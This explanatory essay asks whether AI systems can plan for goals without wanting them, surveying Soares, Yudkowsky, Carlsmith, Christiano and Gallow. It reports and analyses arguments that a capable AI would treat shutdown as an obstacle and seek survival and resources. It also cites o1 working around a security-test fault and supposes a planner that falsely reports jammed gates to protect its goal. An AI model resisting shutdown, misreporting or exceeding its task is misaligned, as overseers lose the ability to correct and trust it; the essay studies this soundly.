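# Can an AI System Plan for a Goal Without Wanting It?

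## What it means to plan for a goal, and what it means to want it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers in the field disagree about whether a system can be skilled at planning for an outcome without wanting it. A system plans when it works out which actions would lead to some outcome. This definition leaves open whether the system is also disposed to bring that outcome about. Much of the worry about powerful AI depends on whether it is, because a machine that would carry out a dangerous plan unasked calls for different precautions from one that devises such a plan on request. The disagreement covers ordinary software, current language models and hypothetical systems more capable than any person, and it draws on an older philosophical literature about what desires are.

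A route finder is one of the clearest examples of planning for a goal without wanting it. A traveller types in a destination and the program returns a list of turns. If a road closes, the program computes another route. If the traveller changes the destination from the airport to the hospital, the program computes a route to the hospital, and the airport has no further effect on the directions. The program does nothing to prevent the traveller from switching it off.

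### Planners, goals and targets

The route finder is a *planner*, a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns actions expected to lead from one to the other. It works by *search*, generating candidate plans or actions, scoring them against a goal and keeping the best. The textbook section *Problem Solving as Search* describes the simplest case, in which the system has a model of the possible states of the world, with no uncertainty, and looks for a path from the current state to a goal state before acting. For a route finder, the states are junctions and the actions are stretches of road. A common method starts at the traveller's junction and repeatedly extends whichever partial route is quickest so far. It drops any slower way of reaching a junction and stops when the quickest partial route ends at the destination. If a road is closed, its link is missing from the map, and the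 same procedure runs on the remaining links.

We can write the program as a function, plan(s, g), where s is the starting point and g is the destination. The goal is an input, like the starting point, and nothing in the procedure favours one goal over another. The program therefore passes a *goal-swap test*, in which someone gives the same system a different goal and checks whether it plans for the new goal or keeps planning for the old one.

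A *terminal goal* is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps reach another. Getting onto the motorway is instrumental to reaching the airport. For the traveller, reaching the airport is probably instrumental too, perhaps to a holiday, but the route finder only computes how to reach g, so g serves as its terminal goal for that query.

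Programmers wrote the route finder by hand, but most current AI systems get their behaviour from training. The *training target* is the result that training rewards or scores, whether or not the trained system comes to aim at it. Even for a very simple machine, the standard of success can differ from anything the machine aims at. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its only rule is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. The designer awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. Under the chapter's assumptions, no other machine can expect to score higher. Yet the rule contains no representation of a clean floor, and once both squares are clean, the machine keeps moving between them even though this earns no extra points. The University of Oxford's *System and agents* contrasts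 a similar cleaning robot with an autonomous car, whose right move depends on the goal it has been given.

In a 2023 forum post, the alignment researcher Nate Soares described *wanting in the behaviourist sense*, which means bringing about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The term makes no claim about feelings or inner states. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, and the female sphex wasp described in *Intelligent Agents* is an example of a low degree. She drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and according to the textbook she will do this dozens of times. The repetition shows that she is following a fixed sequence, although her behaviour looks purposeful without this particular obstacle.

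The route finder copes with obstacles far better than the wasp does, but it takes a driver to get the car to the airport. If the program is connected to a self-driving car, the combined system can get there from anywhere on the map and around any closure. Whether a system wants something in the behaviourist sense can therefore depend on where one draws its boundary.

### Language models, reinforcement learning and scaffolds

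The boundary matters for *language models*. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It then continues whatever text a user supplies. Further training makes it follow instructions, so it usually produces a plan when asked for one.

Part of that further training is often *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score. The score may come from a human rating, a program that checks an answer, or the result of a game. The procedure doesn't determine what the system aims at internally when it scores well.

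A *scaffold* is ordinary software that calls a language model repeatedly, feeds it results and carries out the actions it proposes. A model alone can only produce the words "book the 9.40 train", but the model and scaffold together form a system that can book the ticket.

### Three questions in one

"Can a system plan without wanting?" runs together at least three questions:

1. Can a system plan for X without wanting X?
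2. Can it plan for X without wanting anything at all?
3. Does a system able to plan for X act to bring X about?

Rob Bensinger separated the first two questions in 2023, in the discussion under Soares's post. Another participant had pointed out that people can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Bensinger objected that this changed the subject. The example shows that one can plan for a thing without wanting *that thing*, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't answer the second question, because a person who works out such a plan has some reason for doing so, such as answering a friend's question or winning an argument.

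Humans are poor evidence on the second question, since every human planner wants something. The route finder is better evidence because it plans without obviously wanting anything across queries. But finding a way to the airport is an easy problem with a complete map, and alignment researchers disagree about whether a system can also plan without wanting in long, hard tasks full of surprises.

The third question is about action, and its answer doesn't depend on the answers to the first two. A system with no disposition towards X might still produce a plan that a scaffold then executes. A person can also want something without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Janet, who craves a mango and knows where to buy one but isn't willing to go shopping just now. Similarly, a system that can explain how to get past an obstacle may do nothing when something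 obstructs its own explanation.

### Three senses of "want"

The word "want" can mean a pattern in behaviour, a goal that drives the system's choices, or a felt desire. In a person these usually occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make some, feels an urge for it if she can't, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps returning to that thought. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential to desire.

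The most widely held theory defines desire by its connection to action. In its simple form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, but that would mean that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. A more careful version says that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) likewise describes an account that defines desire by how it works with belief to produce action, without requiring any particular feeling. Others treat feeling as central. Galen Strawson has argued that creatures able to feel pleasure but never to act would still have desires. Timothy Schroeder instead identifies desire with the use of representations to drive reward-based learning, which implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires.

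The dispute in alignment is about the first two senses and leaves felt desire aside. A machine that reliably steered events towards a bad outcome would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing.

#### Wanting as a pattern: the intentional stance

The classic defence of the first sense is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent would trace the flow of energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions, but the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and goals, working out the most rational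 move, and expecting that move. Dennett argued that whether the computer "really" has desires makes no difference to the prediction, and he set that question aside along with the question of its consciousness.

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in steps and claimed more for it. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour this procedure predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

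An obvious objection is that the procedure works on anything. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replied that this gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

A harder objection is that this view seems to make wanting depend on the observer's ignorance. If Martians could predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body as he phoned in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they would not need to talk about beliefs and desires. Dennett answered that they would still miss something real, because countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how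 well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett was willing to count a thermostat as a degenerate case of a system with beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues for a stricter standard. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Describing them all as food-seeking therefore shows what they have in common, which the physiology would not. A thermostat has only one mechanism, and describing it explains everything the thermostat does.

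Applying the stance to the route finder, someone who knows the roads but not the code can predict its output by supposing that it wants the quickest way to the hospital, though they must suppose a different desire for the next query. Alternatively, they can suppose a single standing desire to give the quickest route to whatever destination the traveller types in. Both descriptions predict the same turns. Dennett accepts that rival interpretations can do about equally well, which is harmless for his purposes. It is awkward for alignment, because a system that wants X and a system that wants to answer questions about X may behave alike for a long time before they start to behave differently.

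#### Wanting as what drives the choice

One way to tell such systems apart is to change the situation. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a forum essay on AI risk, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, but the lookup program loses to almost anyone. On the essay's account, attributing a goal to a system means predicting what it will do in new circumstances like these. Several researchers have since tried to turn this idea into formal measures of goal-directedness.

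Whether the program's goal changed in this example depends on how we describe the goal. If the goal is to win, it stayed the same when the rules changed, and the searching program kept pursuing it. That makes the program sound like something that wants to win. If the goal is to get three in a row, someone replaced it with its opposite and the program immediately planned for the new goal, which makes it sound like the route finder.

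Checking whether a system contains a search procedure doesn't settle whether it is goal-directed either. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that a program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, which nobody would call a goal in the relevant sense. It also notes that many people are goal-directed even though no single goal built into their brains selects their actions.

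In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith writes that most alignment arguments assume an AI system has a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of the system's model of the world and its skill at reasoning about how to achieve a goal. Changing the goal in such a system redirects all of its skill. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness and thinks it is an open question whether neural networks have it. They might instead have messy goal-directedness, a tangle of habits, impulses and local rules of thumb in which nobody can draw a firm line between goals and abilities. He places humans somewhere in the middle, since they can reason their way through a task they have never seen before but also act on impulse.

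When an agent's values and abilities are intertwined, it may not pursue a different goal equally well. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work for its own sake, and the other is an animal-rights advocate who plans to donate his wages. The advocate will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because the compassion that sets his goals also slows him down.

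### Five cases

The table puts five planners, two of them living, against four checks. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Case | Gets round obstacles | Follows a swapped goal | Acts unasked | Resists being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route finder | Yes, on the map | Yes, at once | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Only if someone changes its scoring or retrains it | No | No; it fights checkmate and ignores the power switch |
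| Prompted language model | Often, when told of them | Usually | No, unless a scaffold keeps calling it | Cannot, if it only returns text; an empirical matter inside a scaffold |
| Novelist plotting a robbery | Yes, on the page | Yes, if the plot changes | Writes unasked, robs nobody | Might defend the book, not the robbery |
| Hungry rat | Yes, in many ways | No; nobody can hand it a new goal by request | Yes | Yes |

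The rat comes closest to wanting in every sense. Its "no" in the second column counts in favour of wanting, because it keeps pursuing food even if an experimenter would prefer it to pursue something else. Dennett describes a similar case, in which a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its training.

The chess engine shows how narrow a want can be. Against an opponent it is as persistent as anything on the list, and a player can predict its moves well by treating it as wanting to win. But it doesn't resist being switched off, because its search covers only legal moves and their consequences, and someone pulling out the plug isn't among them. To resist being stopped, a system needs a model of the world that includes being stopped, an action that would prevent it, and a goal that being stopped would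 frustrate. The engine lacks the first two. An AI agent with access to its own servers might have both, and then whether it resists depends on its goal.

Both sides of the dispute can cite the novelist who plots a robbery for a book. The novelist may devise a good plan without wanting to carry it out, so it is plainly possible to plan for X without wanting X. But the novelist plots the robbery out of a desire to finish the book, which would become apparent if someone tried to take the manuscript away. A prompted language model can produce a similar robbery plot, but it is much harder to say whether anything in the model corresponds to that desire.

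## The view that hard, long tasks require wanting something

Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger hold that a system can plan without wanting only when the problem is easy. All three have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They think a system that can finish long, hard tasks full of surprises will want something in the behaviourist sense, though they don't claim that every skill involves wanting.

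The main statement of the view is Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Some people had said that language models turned out not to want very much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven machines would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of 2023 were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects of a new kind or a long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He took not wanting much and being poor at long tasks to be more or less the same fact. He wrote that imagining an AI that succeeds at long tasks without wanting more is imagining a contradiction, or at least something extremely surprising.

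### From obstacles to wanting

Soares argues that long tasks take place in a large world that the system can only partly observe, so it will meet obstacles that nobody listed beforehand. To finish, it has to notice each obstacle, work out what has gone wrong, find a way past it and resume pursuing the same result. If it switched to a new goal at every obstacle, it would seldom reach the original result. But a system that keeps returning to one result, whatever gets in the way, by definition wants that result in the behaviourist sense, which is why Soares calls his point almost tautological.

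He illustrates the definition with an example paraphrased from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender filled with oranges spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, even if we didn't know what mechanism was responsible.

Long tasks demand so much persistence because each added obstacle is another chance to fail. Suppose a project has *n* obstacles, the system overcomes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ends the project. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*.

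| Chance of overcoming each obstacle | 10 obstacles | 50 obstacles | 500 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | About 60% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | About 60% |

If failing to get past any one of 50 obstacles ends a project, a system that gets past 90% of obstacles will almost always fail, while one that gets past 99% will succeed more often than not. The odds are better in real projects because people can often repeat a failed step. Still, any training that rewards finishing long projects will strongly favour systems that recover from setbacks.

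The arithmetic is the same for a system with a lasting goal of its own and for one that rereads its goal in an instruction before every step. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has objected that the argument conflates these kinds of wanting.

Soares counts a chess program as having a small amount of want, because being able to win however the opponent moves is the same as being able to steer the board to checkmate. Logan Zoellner, commenting under the post, objected that the program does nothing if he overturns the board, swaps the pieces mid-game or refuses to make the moves it chooses. He argued that if this program counts as wanting to win, then wanting in this sense doesn't help us predict how an AI will behave in the real world. If it doesn't count, then a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

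The reply to Zoellner is that the engine's training limits what it can aim at. The moves it searches don't involve overturning the board or the power switch. A system that learned to run a company, however, would have to learn to get around obstacles such as uncooperative people and broken equipment.

This reply preserves the definition, but it also partly supports Zoellner's position. If training sets the limits of what a system can aim at, then a program could work relentlessly on software bugs without pursuing anything else. Soares therefore needs the further premise that persistence becomes more general as tasks become broader.

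### Wanting by degrees

Yudkowsky and Soares defend something like that premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. The third chapter, "Learning to Want", is about how machines could come to want things. *Resources for Chapter 3* again defines wanting by what a system reliably brings about, not by what it feels.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The book defines wanting by behaviour, so saying that computers have no inner desires doesn't answer its argument. A better challenge would be to ask, as Dennett did of the lectern, whether talk of wants helps us predict anything about the machine that we didn't already know.

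*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, argues that describing a system as wanting something helps predict its behavior, and that the predictions improve by degrees. A rock rolling downhill has no wants, because it will stop in the first ravine. If it kept changing course to avoid ravines until it reached the bottom, it would behave as though it wanted to be lower. A thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit has a very slight want. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater indefinitely, because it has no expectation of how the reading should respond to heating.

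Yudkowsky and Soares correct the usual story about the sphex wasp. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre did report moving one wasp's prey forty times and seeing her inspect her burrow again each time. But when he did the same with another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged her prey straight inside after two or three repetitions. She behaved as though she could learn that a policy had failed. A beaver can probably do better. Yudkowsky and Soares, who admit they are not beaver experts, speculate that it may treat any leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and may learn to avoid twigs that look like the rotten ones that broke.

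Yudkowsky and Soares use two drivers to explain why memorised responses give way to planning. One driver has memorised a list of turns, such as a sharp left at the petrol station, while the other has learned a map and can plan a path between any two points. The second driver can handle new journeys much sooner, so a process that rewards success will tend to replace memorised responses with a model of the world and a search for plans. They argue that this happens gradually, since even a little planning is useful. If extra flexibility brought no benefit until an animal reached human intelligence, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's and used as little energy.

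The comparison is better evidence for the value of maps and search than for the value of a fixed goal. The driver with the map does well partly because the destination can change, as it can in a route finder. An animal needs goals of its own because nobody else supplies them. An AI company can supply a goal with each request, so the evolutionary history doesn't show whether a trained system would need to keep a goal from one request to the next.

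Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the difficulty of the tasks that companies want done. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through setbacks, deciding what it needs to know, or running its own experiments. They answer "Possibly", because the cure might be a simple drug. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a driven system, though they are unsure, and that curing ageing almost certainly would. This claim is more cautious than the near-tautology of 2023. It implies that some impressive tasks require little wanting, and that nobody knows in advance which ones.

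Yudkowsky and Soares also cite an incident in which OpenAI's model o1 worked around a fault in a computer-security test. Its developers had trained it to solve puzzles in general and had not set out to make a hacker, so Yudkowsky and Soares take its persistence as a sign that drive comes automatically with skill. The incident is some evidence that persistence can spread beyond the tasks used in training. But o1 was still working on the problem its testers had given it, and a planner pursuing someone else's goal would do the same.

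### Why a long plan needs a planner inside it

One apparent way to avoid a persistent machine is to have an AI write out a complete plan and then switch it off. People could read the plan and carry it out themselves unless it looked dangerous. Soares argued against this proposal before his 2023 post, in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum dialogue that imagines asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. He said the full plan for a sufficiently complicated task would be too big for anyone to write in advance.

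A plan that covers everything an opponent might do quickly becomes too long for any book to hold. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that in chess, one move by White and one by Black could go about 1,000 different ways, and that a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which gives about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A plan for White alone would be shorter because it needs only one move for each position White might face. But it would still have to cover about 30 possible replies by Black each time, or roughly 10⁵⁹ lines of play over 40 rounds. A chess program avoids the problem by waiting to see what the opponent does and choosing a move only for the position on the board.

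Soares thinks scientific research is harder to plan in advance than chess. A complete plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and there would soon be too many branches to count. A surprising result may also force a scientist to rethink what kinds of things exist and which questions make sense. Someone writing the whole plan in advance would have to do that rethinking for every surprise that might occur, while a working scientist only has to do it for the ones that do. Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. The instruction "do some science and digest the results" is short because it leaves most of the thinking to whoever follows it.

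Soares lists what a machine could return if someone asked it for a plan of this kind:

- It could report that it found no plan.
- It could run out of time or memory.
- It could propose a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold.
- It could ask for a steady supply of observations and return one action at a time, usually without an explanation that people could follow.

A machine that gives either of the first two answers is useless for the task. If the plan includes a reasoner, people have to make sure that the reasoner is safe, which they can't do by reading the plan. If the machine chooses each action as observations arrive, it is itself the running reasoner, and calling it an adviser is falsely reassuring.

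The argument depends on there being no short cut, and other participants looked for one in chess. They asked whether a superintelligent author could write a book that would let a beginner beat a world champion. One of them imagined a beginner who had memorised 1,000 moves and an opponent whose replies were highly predictable. If the champion makes the expected reply 98% of the time, a line of 40 moves will go as planned about 45% of the time. The plan fails if the champion suspects something and plays an odd move early on. The participant concluded that plans made in advance fail in large, chaotic domains and succeed in small, narrow ones. Soares allowed that curing cancer might be one of the easier tasks, if an enormous amount of fast trial and error would be enough.

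Another reply in the discussion, *Looking at the A substitution, why doesn't this argument work?*, suggests that under a sensible chess plan, the player would open with a particular pawn, look at the board after the opponent's reply and ask for another plan. This is the last option on Soares's list, and he is right that the machine is then choosing the whole course of play. But a route finder also recalculates after each wrong turn, and that doesn't show that it wants to reach the airport. The argument does establish that something has to keep thinking during a long task, but it doesn't settle whether that thing must have a goal of its own.

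### Wanting something other than the training target

In his post, Soares also claims that the wanting a system needs in order to hit training target X doesn't have to be a want for X. He says he supports this with "even less argument" than his first claim. He expects an AI's actual goals to be a tangle of things that went along with X during training.

Soares's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced creatures that wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. At the time, pursuing those things led to many descendants. Soares imagines aliens watching early humans and concluding that they were trying to spread their genes. Once humans invented birth control, it became clear that they had been pursuing other things.

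In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted during training, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI became more intelligent or its surroundings changed.

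They add that when sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, very few rushed to take it. They also describe an informal online poll about a "shady superbeing" who offers, for one dollar, to place one of your chromosomes in each of a million children. Since people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% declined. When the price rose to $10,000, only 30% accepted. They warn against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents weren't a representative sample and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

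The human case proves that an optimising process can produce a capable agent that doesn't aim at what the process rewarded. How likely this is for AI depends on how closely training resembles natural selection. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that evolution couldn't have aimed human desires directly at genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. Language models learn from a vast quantity of human writing and probably acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can attach motives to those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a system may understand honesty without caring about it, but he argues that AI training can at least draw on a concept of the desired motive, which evolution couldn't do.

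A commenter under Soares's post also questioned the example of the aliens. People were trying to prevent pregnancy long before modern contraception, and an Egyptian medical papyrus from around 1850 BC contains contraceptive recipes, so observant aliens would have noticed the mismatch early. This suggests that a careful AI developer might detect the wrong goals before a system became powerful. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues something other than its training target in new conditions, show that the mismatch can occur in machines too.

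### Shutdown as one more obstacle

Soares combines his two claims to reach the conclusion that worries him. Suppose people give an AI harder problems than any it faced in training, and it has to become smarter and invent new tools to solve them. By then it is very good at noticing, understanding and getting past obstacles. If people discover that it is pursuing neither what they trained it to pursue nor what they asked for, and they try to shut it down, Soares concludes that it will treat their attempt as another obstacle to get past.

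This step doesn't require the AI to fear death or hate anyone. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom have to stop for fuel. Likewise, a superintelligence would usually need to keep running to achieve its goals, whatever they were, so it would have a reason to survive even without an instinct for self-preservation. They expect it to seek resources and better technology for similar reasons. Sable, the fictional AI in the second part of their book, shows how such tendencies might begin. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, training on mathematics problems leaves Sable with habits of pursuing knowledge, probing the limits of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource, and it carries these habits into work outside mathematics.

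The inference that a system able to overcome ordinary obstacles will also resist shutdown is weaker than the inference that long tasks require persistence. Another commenter under the 2023 post argued that if Soares's claim is as trivial as he suggests, only trivial consequences can follow from it. To achieve a result with probability *p*, a system can leave some obstacles unovercome, as long as their combined probability is at most 1 − *p*. If operators interrupt one run in 1,000, a system could stop whenever they told it to and still succeed 99% of the time. Soares has to assume that skill at overcoming other obstacles will carry over to shutdown. That may well happen, particularly in a system that understands what shutdown would do to its project, but it doesn't follow from success at long tasks alone.

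#### Goals that dissolve

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, raised a different doubt in the discussion. She said that some of her goals, such as eating and keeping warm, have lasted since birth, but many others form and later disappear without resistance. She compared these to an apple-pie business in a well-run economy. The business starts when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, and "make apple pies" never becomes a goal that tries to keep itself going forever.

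Another participant answered that the pie business is only an instrumental goal. Its owner wants money, status or security for a family, and those wants persist. The reply was that the line between terminal and instrumental goals is often unclear in humans. A desire that begins as a means to money may become a habit that would survive if the person stopped caring about money. Salamon agreed, and suggested that AI systems might be more likely to develop desires like this than a fixed set of values. Her example was a Go player's sense of which moves are elegant, which feels like a preference in its own right but changes with experience.

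Salamon's examples show that someone can persist for months without a fixed terminal goal, but they leave open whether a temporary goal is harmless while it lasts. An AI halfway through a six-month project might resist interruption until the project was over. That depends on whether the AI would drop the goal when told to stop, as the owner of the pie business closes it when profits fall, or would treat the order as an obstacle.

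#### Do random desires favour survival?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests whether almost any goal would give an AI a reason to survive. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that she has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents these desires as a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that satisfy Sia better. He then specifies a decision and works out which act would have the highest expected value for her. An act is convergent in a weak sense if random desires make her more likely to choose it than she would be if she chose among the available acts at random.

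Gallow distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that resources would help Sia if she had them, and that she would try to get them. The first could be true even if the second is false. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, if all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind or gather resources would only delay the delivery.

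He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. But he finds that Sia would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. She would tend to leave less to chance because a gamble's expected value is an average of the values of its possible outcomes. If she can instead have any one of those outcomes for certain, the gamble can never be better than the best of them.

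A toy calculation shows what the bias towards later choices could mean for shutdown. Suppose that accepting shutdown leads to outcome A and staying on leads to outcome B. If the values of A and B are independent draws from the same distribution, Sia prefers to stay on half the time. If staying on would instead let her choose later between B and a third outcome, C, she will stay on if either beats A, which happens two times in three. With 99 outcomes to choose from, she would stay on 99 times in 100. Her chance of staying on therefore depends heavily on how many options survival would give her and how many different outcomes might follow her shutdown. Gallow accepts that having more choices may overlap with survival or power in particular decisions, but denies that they are the same thing. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence would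 lead to catastrophe by default.

His result weakens the claim that a system with almost any goal will try to survive. It bears less directly on Soares's argument, which concerns systems that training has selected for getting past obstacles. Such a system's desires wouldn't be a random sample. Training might make the system more tenacious than Sia, or more likely to stop when asked.

### Accepting the link and avoiding the danger

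Some critics agree with Soares that long tasks require something like wanting, but deny that disaster follows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took this position in 2024 when he assessed the post for LessWrong's annual review of older work. He thought its main insight was correct and already familiar. Language models don't work hard at long-range goals on their own, which relieves people who worry about AI but disappoints people who want an AI that can found and run a company. The latter are trying to change this, and if they succeed, the reason for relief will be gone.

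Byrnes nevertheless voted against including the post among the year's best, partly because it ignored well-known reasons for hope. He named three:

- An AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, as people often do. If the second want is strong enough, it will win when they conflict.
- Developers might build the want for a long-range result in such a way that it never makes betraying them look attractive. One proposal is process-based feedback, which scores each step by how good it looks to a reviewer and ignores the final outcome. Byrnes doubts that this would work well in practice but considers the idea sound.
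- People could decline to build systems that pursue long-range goals on their own, and keep a human involved instead. He acknowledges that there is strong economic pressure in the other direction.

The shutdown argument doesn't account for the possibility of a second want. Soares's reasoning implies that a capable system will keep returning to its target, but it leaves open what the target includes. For example, a builder can be determined to finish a house and still be unwilling to bribe an inspector who refuses to approve it.

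Carlsmith develops a similar answer in his response to the 2025 book. He accepts that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with all its power, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. He also thinks current methods will probably give AI systems motives that are strange to us. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, rather than one that can safely optimise the whole future, and that the most important motives for this purpose are those that lead it to reject rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown. These motives apply to the act itself, much as an honest person doesn't calculate the consequences before refusing to lie.

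In Carlsmith's account, an AI's decision to go rogue depends on how much it wants the power it could gain, how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the rogue act, and how much it fears the results of failure. Strange long-term goals may increase its desire for power without determining the other three factors. Its aversion to rogue acts doesn't have to work like a human conscience, as long as it holds up in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no human would.

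This gives developers more room for error than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, but it relies on the aversion persisting in situations unlike those in training. Carlsmith acknowledges the familiar problem that an AI with even some long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy its scruples don't rule out, and a good planner will be better at finding one. Strange motives also make it harder for people to predict how those scruples will apply to a new case. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on with machines smarter than humans.

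## The view that planning skill can serve a goal supplied from outside

Byrnes and Carlsmith accept that a capable system will want something, and they look for another desire that would restrain that one. Other critics doubt that a system has to want an outcome to complete long tasks. Paul Christiano made this case in the discussion under Soares's post, as did Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and a pseudonymous forum author called porby. None of them thinks powerful AI is safe by default. They claim that a system can use its planning skill to pursue a goal that somebody else supplies, so success at a long task is poor evidence that the system cares about the result.

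### One planner, two opposite requests

Christiano considers a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" He thinks it is unclear whether such a system wants X. To find out, we can apply the goal-swap test and ask it which action would maximise Y. If it plans for Y just as well, its skill consists of procedures for working out the consequences of actions, which work for either goal.

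Suppose a town uses a planner to manage its reservoir. The planner has data on the weather, the rivers, the pumps and the gates, and it predicts the water level in September for each of three actions.

| Action | Predicted level | Rank when the goal is a full reservoir | Rank when the goal is an empty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gates and pump water in | 95% | 1 | 3 |
| Leave the gates half open | 60% | 2 | 2 |
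| Open the gates fully | 15% | 3 | 1 |

During a drought, a town asks an AI planner to keep as much water as possible behind its dam, and the planner recommends closing the gates. Then engineers find a crack in the dam and ask for as little water behind it as possible, so the planner recommends opening them. Nearly all the planner's skill is in predicting the water level for each gate setting, and those predictions are the same for both requests. The request only determines whether the planner picks the setting with the highest or the lowest predicted level. A planner that itself wanted to keep the water might respond to the engineers by recommending half-open gates, or by falsely reporting that the gates had jammed.

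However, swapping a goal for its opposite can miss a weak attachment. Suppose the planner has a hidden bonus of λ points for every percentage point of water. When the engineers ask for an empty reservoir, it scores each action as (λ − 1) × level. If λ is 2, the planner closes the gates and fails the test, but if λ is 0.5, it opens them fully, as a planner with no bonus would.

A request about something else can reveal the weaker attachment. Suppose the engineers ask for the cheapest repair schedule. One schedule costs $10,000 and leaves the reservoir 40% full, while another costs $12,000 and leaves it 70% full. If the planner subtracts one point for each thousand dollars and adds λ points for each percent full, then with a λ of 0.5 it gives the first schedule −10 + 20 = 10 points and the second −12 + 35 = 23 points, so it recommends the more expensive one. The goal-swap argument is therefore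 much stronger for a planner that follows many different goals than for one that has followed a single reversal.

A planner that follows every request might still want something, such as to give good answers. That would leave Bensinger's second question open. But this want would differ from the one Soares worries about, because a system that wants to answer well has no obvious reason to defend the reservoir against the engineers.

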